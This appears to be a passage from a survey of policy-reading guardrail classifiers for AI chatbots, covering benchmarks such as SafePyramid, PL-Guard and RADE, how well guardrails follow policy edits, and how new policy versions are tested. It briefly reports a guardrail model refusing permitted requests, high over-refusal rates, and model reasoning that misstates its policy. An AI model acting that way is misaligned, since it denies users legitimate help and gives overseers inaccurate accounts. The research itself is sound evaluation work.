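The two open models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take a policy and a piece of content, and return a classification with the reasoning behind it. An ordinary safety classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples without the policy text, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, to change policies on live products, which it often launches under strict policies and adjusts as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total computing power. Policies can also be shared as text, such as the set in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which is written as prompts for these models.

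In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. Accuracy was modest, with gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scoring 46.3%, the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

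Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tried to make such a guardrail faster in *LPG*. Their Latent Policy Guardrail does most of its reasoning in ten internal steps without writing them out. Four steps cover the user's intent, and six cover which rules apply. It then prints a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3", so a reviewer can look up the rule. It took about 0.75 seconds per case, compared with 8.4 seconds for a model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning, and it was more accurate. It scored 97% on a benchmark where a single rule settles each case and 72% on one whose policies average about 14 rules, for an average of 84.5%.

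### SafePyramid

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply long policies. It paired each of 1,000 user-chatbot conversations with three policies and asked the models to list every rule the conversation violated.

- **Level 0** has about 16 independent rules per policy. Some are on the topic of the conversation but don't apply to it.
- **Level 1** adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. In one privacy case, a user's research project and interest in location data trigger a requirement for written consent, which turns an otherwise acceptable answer into a violation.
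- **Level 2** rewrites the policy in an invented vocabulary that the policy itself defines, with about 33 rules. A model can't fall back on what it already knows about safety.

The researchers tested ten frontier models and five guard models. Only the two gpt-oss-safeguard models could produce a list of violations from a whole policy, so the researchers tested all five guards, along with GPT-5.5, on one rule at a time. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the list was exactly right:

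| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole policy at once* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| Eight other frontier models | 39.2–53.8 | 19.3–31.9 | 3.5–13.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| *One rule at a time* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
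| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

On Level 1, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b went from 2% to 42% when it judged one rule at a time, but the test made this easier by supplying each rule with the relevant parts of the policy already organised. A company that wanted the same benefit would have to record which exceptions belong to which rule and update that record after every amendment, which is part of the work of encoding the policy. It would also have to pay for about 29 model calls per conversation.

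On Level 0, the models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the sentence negated it. On Level 1, they tended to apply an exception because of one phrase, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out. More reasoning helped with the harder policies. On a looser score that tolerates a few errors, GPT-5.5 gained 5.5 points on Level 1 and 14.5 on Level 2 when it moved from low to maximum reasoning effort.

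These scores make policy-reading guardrails look worse than they are. A guardrail that only has to block a bad answer needs to find just one of its six or seven violations. On Level 0, GPT-5.5's answers differed from the answer key on only about 10% of the rules listed in either. The answer key also came from language models, though experts agreed with more than 90% of a sample. If even 1% of the labels on individual rules were wrong, about 28% of Level 2 cases would have an error in their key. Few real amendments introduce a whole new vocabulary, and newer models would probably score higher.

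Guardrail models can apply short written policies very accurately. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept an operation fixed and varied the evidence that someone had authorised it, for example by revoking a delegation. A gpt-oss-safeguard model and Qwen3.5-27B each decided all 160 written cases correctly. The gpt-oss-safeguard model's accuracy fell to 84.2% when it was instead given formal rules in Cedar and a similar language, mostly because it refused permitted requests. A two-page refund policy is closer to the written cases than to SafePyramid.

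### Editing the policy to see whether decisions change

Reading the written policy keeps a guardrail current only if the model follows edits to it. Li and colleagues tested this with conversations that broke a rule, deleting that rule from the policy so that "safe" became the right answer. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply user-supplied policies, did so in only 36%. Shuffling the rules cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%, so an editor who moved a paragraph could change decisions without changing the policy.

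*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes policy edits much like the shop's. Jev-Guard is a small classifier with two outputs: "compliant" or "violation", and "safe" or "unsafe". When the researchers cut a data retention limit from 90 days to 30, the compliance output stayed at "compliant" for all six actions that had become violations. The safety output marked all six unsafe, but it also marked 14-day storage unsafe, which both versions allow. Another edit split a category into finer ones. Accuracy was 83% overall, but the model misjudged all four actions that needed the new categories. The other 20 cases masked this failure in the overall score, so a company should score the cases an amendment affects separately.

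Larger models also have trouble. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same image under policies that allowed it and policies that blocked it. GPT-5.4 made the right decision 68% of the time but scored 45.5 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit only for handling the change of policy. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 50.6, and Llama Guard 4, a specialised guardrail, scored 1.6.

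A likely explanation, from *SingGuard* (2026), is that guardrails learn to associate certain content with fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt doesn't necessarily change the verdict. The usual remedy is to train on edited policies with corrected labels. Song and colleagues' own model, trained on matched pairs, reached 72.1. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail for agents on policies with altered thresholds, permissions and exceptions. It identified exactly which rules were violated in 77% of their test cases, some of which had as many as 100 rules, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2. On another group's benchmark, however, GPT-5.2 scored 83% and the guardrail 71%. Such training helps, but a company's next amendment may not resemble the edits in the training data.

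### PL-Guard, a middle course

*PL-Guard* leaves the reading of conversations to a model but keeps the policy in explicit rules. The model answers "true" or "false" to a set of predicates, which are statements such as "the request is harmful". The guardrail takes the probabilities *q* that the model gives to each word and computes

p = q(true) / (q(true) + q(false))

If the model gives "true" 0.60 and "false" 0.20, the predicate has a probability of 0.75. Rules in ProbLog, a version of Prolog that handles probabilities, then combine the predicates. The simplest policy has two main rules:

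```
unsafe answer if
    the request is harmful
    and the response gives harmful instructions

needless refusal if
    the request is harmless in context
    and the response refuses
```

In one published example, a user asks how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refuses. The model gives 0.867 to "the response refuses" and 0.621 to "the request is harmless in context". ProbLog treats the two as independent and multiplies them:

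0.867 × 0.621 ≈ 0.54

The guardrail first checks for an unsafe answer, whose probability of 0.25 is below the 0.5 threshold. It then checks for a needless refusal, whose probability is just above the threshold, so it tells the chatbot to answer helpfully. If the second predicate had scored 0.57 instead of 0.621, the product would have been 0.49 and the guardrail would have let the refusal stand.

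Because the guardrail multiplies the probabilities of a ban's conditions, an amendment that adds a condition can stop it from acting even when every condition is probably met. Suppose a ban has two conditions, each with a probability of 0.8. The product is 0.64, so the guardrail acts. If an amendment adds a third condition with a probability of 0.75, the product falls to 0.48 and the guardrail does nothing. Anyone who adds a condition should therefore retest cases that plainly meet it.

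How much work an amendment takes depends on whether the predicates already exist. These examples use a more detailed version of the policy, with 16 predicates:

| Change to the policy | Edit needed |
|---|---|
| Ban specific commands or targets in answers to hacking requests | One new rule, since both predicates exist |
| Count a new kind of joke as figurative language | A new description for one predicate, same rules |
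| Ban help with obtaining another person's official records without authority | New predicates for other people's records and for authority, plus a rule |

The last change would address a failure in the published tests. A user asked how to get someone else's official record. The model assigned probabilities of 0.060 to "harmful request" and 0.107 to "harmful instructions", so the probability of an unsafe answer was about 0.006, and the guardrail let the chatbot explain which office to contact. The rules combined the numbers correctly, but no predicate represented whose record it was. The researchers concede that the answer was arguably safe.

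They tested PL-Guard on 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, with the same 2024 model, Phi-3, behind every method:

| Method | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the chatbot's prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard, 16 predicates | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Increasing the number of predicates from 4 to 16 improved both figures, with no further change at 24. People wrote the predicates and rules with help from GPT-5.5, so PL-Guard's encoding still needs maintenance, although it is smaller than a full set of symbolic rules.

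### What reading the policy gives up

Unlike a symbolic guardrail, one that reads the policy can't guarantee repeatable decisions, but it can come close if its settings are fixed and its output is short. Li and colleagues ran theirs 15 times with random sampling switched on, and its accuracy barely changed. But other small changes can alter decisions. When Jing and colleagues switched from asking for a single decision to asking for a decision in a fixed, structured format, in five of six comparisons the model approved some legitimate requests it had previously blocked and blocked others it had approved. A new version of the model from its supplier could have the same effect, even if the policy stayed the same.

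Reviewers also have less evidence of how these guardrails reach a verdict. *PolicyLLM*, which proposes checked rules instead, argues that prompt-based methods leave no record of which rules applied. That claim is too strong for a guardrail that cites a rule number, but a citation doesn't prove that the rule determined the verdict. OpenAI warns that its models' written reasoning can misstate the policy they were given.

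The greater loss is the exhaustive comparison of versions that Cedar's solver allows before release. With a written policy, a company can only try examples. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for this:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the decisions of the two versions on a request x, and D is the share of test requests on which they differ. Suppose the shop has 1,000 past refunds, of which 20 were unapproved and between $30 and $50. Lowering the limit to $30 should change exactly those 20 decisions, so D should be 2%. But 10 correct changes and 10 mistakes would also give 2%, so somebody has to read the requests whose decisions changed. If repeated runs of the same guardrail under the same policy give different decisions on 1% of refunds, some of the differences between versions will be noise. If the two versions agree on 1,000 randomly chosen requests,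 the true rate of differences could still be as high as 0.3%.

Many rules don't require this trade-off, since simple symbolic checks could enforce most of the requirements that Hong and colleagues examined. The shop could check the amount in code and leave "explicitly asks" to a model that reads the policy. If the limit changed, the shop would then have to update both the code and the document.

### Versions and tests for the document

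Replacing a document is easy, but someone has to replace the copy the agent reads when the new policy takes effect. The financial services agent that kept making a discontinued identity check looked up the policy text, so it had no encoded rule to update. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* notes that current agent software has no built-in way to keep policy versions in step with a company's compliance documents.

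Effective dates cause the same trouble here as in code. A document saved before its start date may apply too early, and some requests still need the old text after that date. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) therefore treats the policy version and the time of the decision as inputs to every decision, and keeps a rule's publication date separate from its effective date. It reviews an old decision by rerunning the request under the old policy. A guardrail that reads the policy would also need the old model and prompt to do this.

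*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a release process that would suit a written policy. An editor changes a copy of the policy instead of the live version. The copy must pass tests on clear-cut cases, on attacks and difficult cases, and on a sample of real traffic. It then runs in shadow mode, where it is applied to live requests without affecting them. If it fails, the old policy stays in force.

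The written policy can also be wrong. *PolicyBank* distinguishes an agent that misapplies a policy from a policy that fails to express what its owner wanted, and builds tests from cases where a benchmark's written policy and its expected answers disagree. Reading the policy more accurately would not fix those cases or settle what "over 65" means in the food assistance rules. Without an encoding, the model could even interpret the phrase differently from one applicant to the next.
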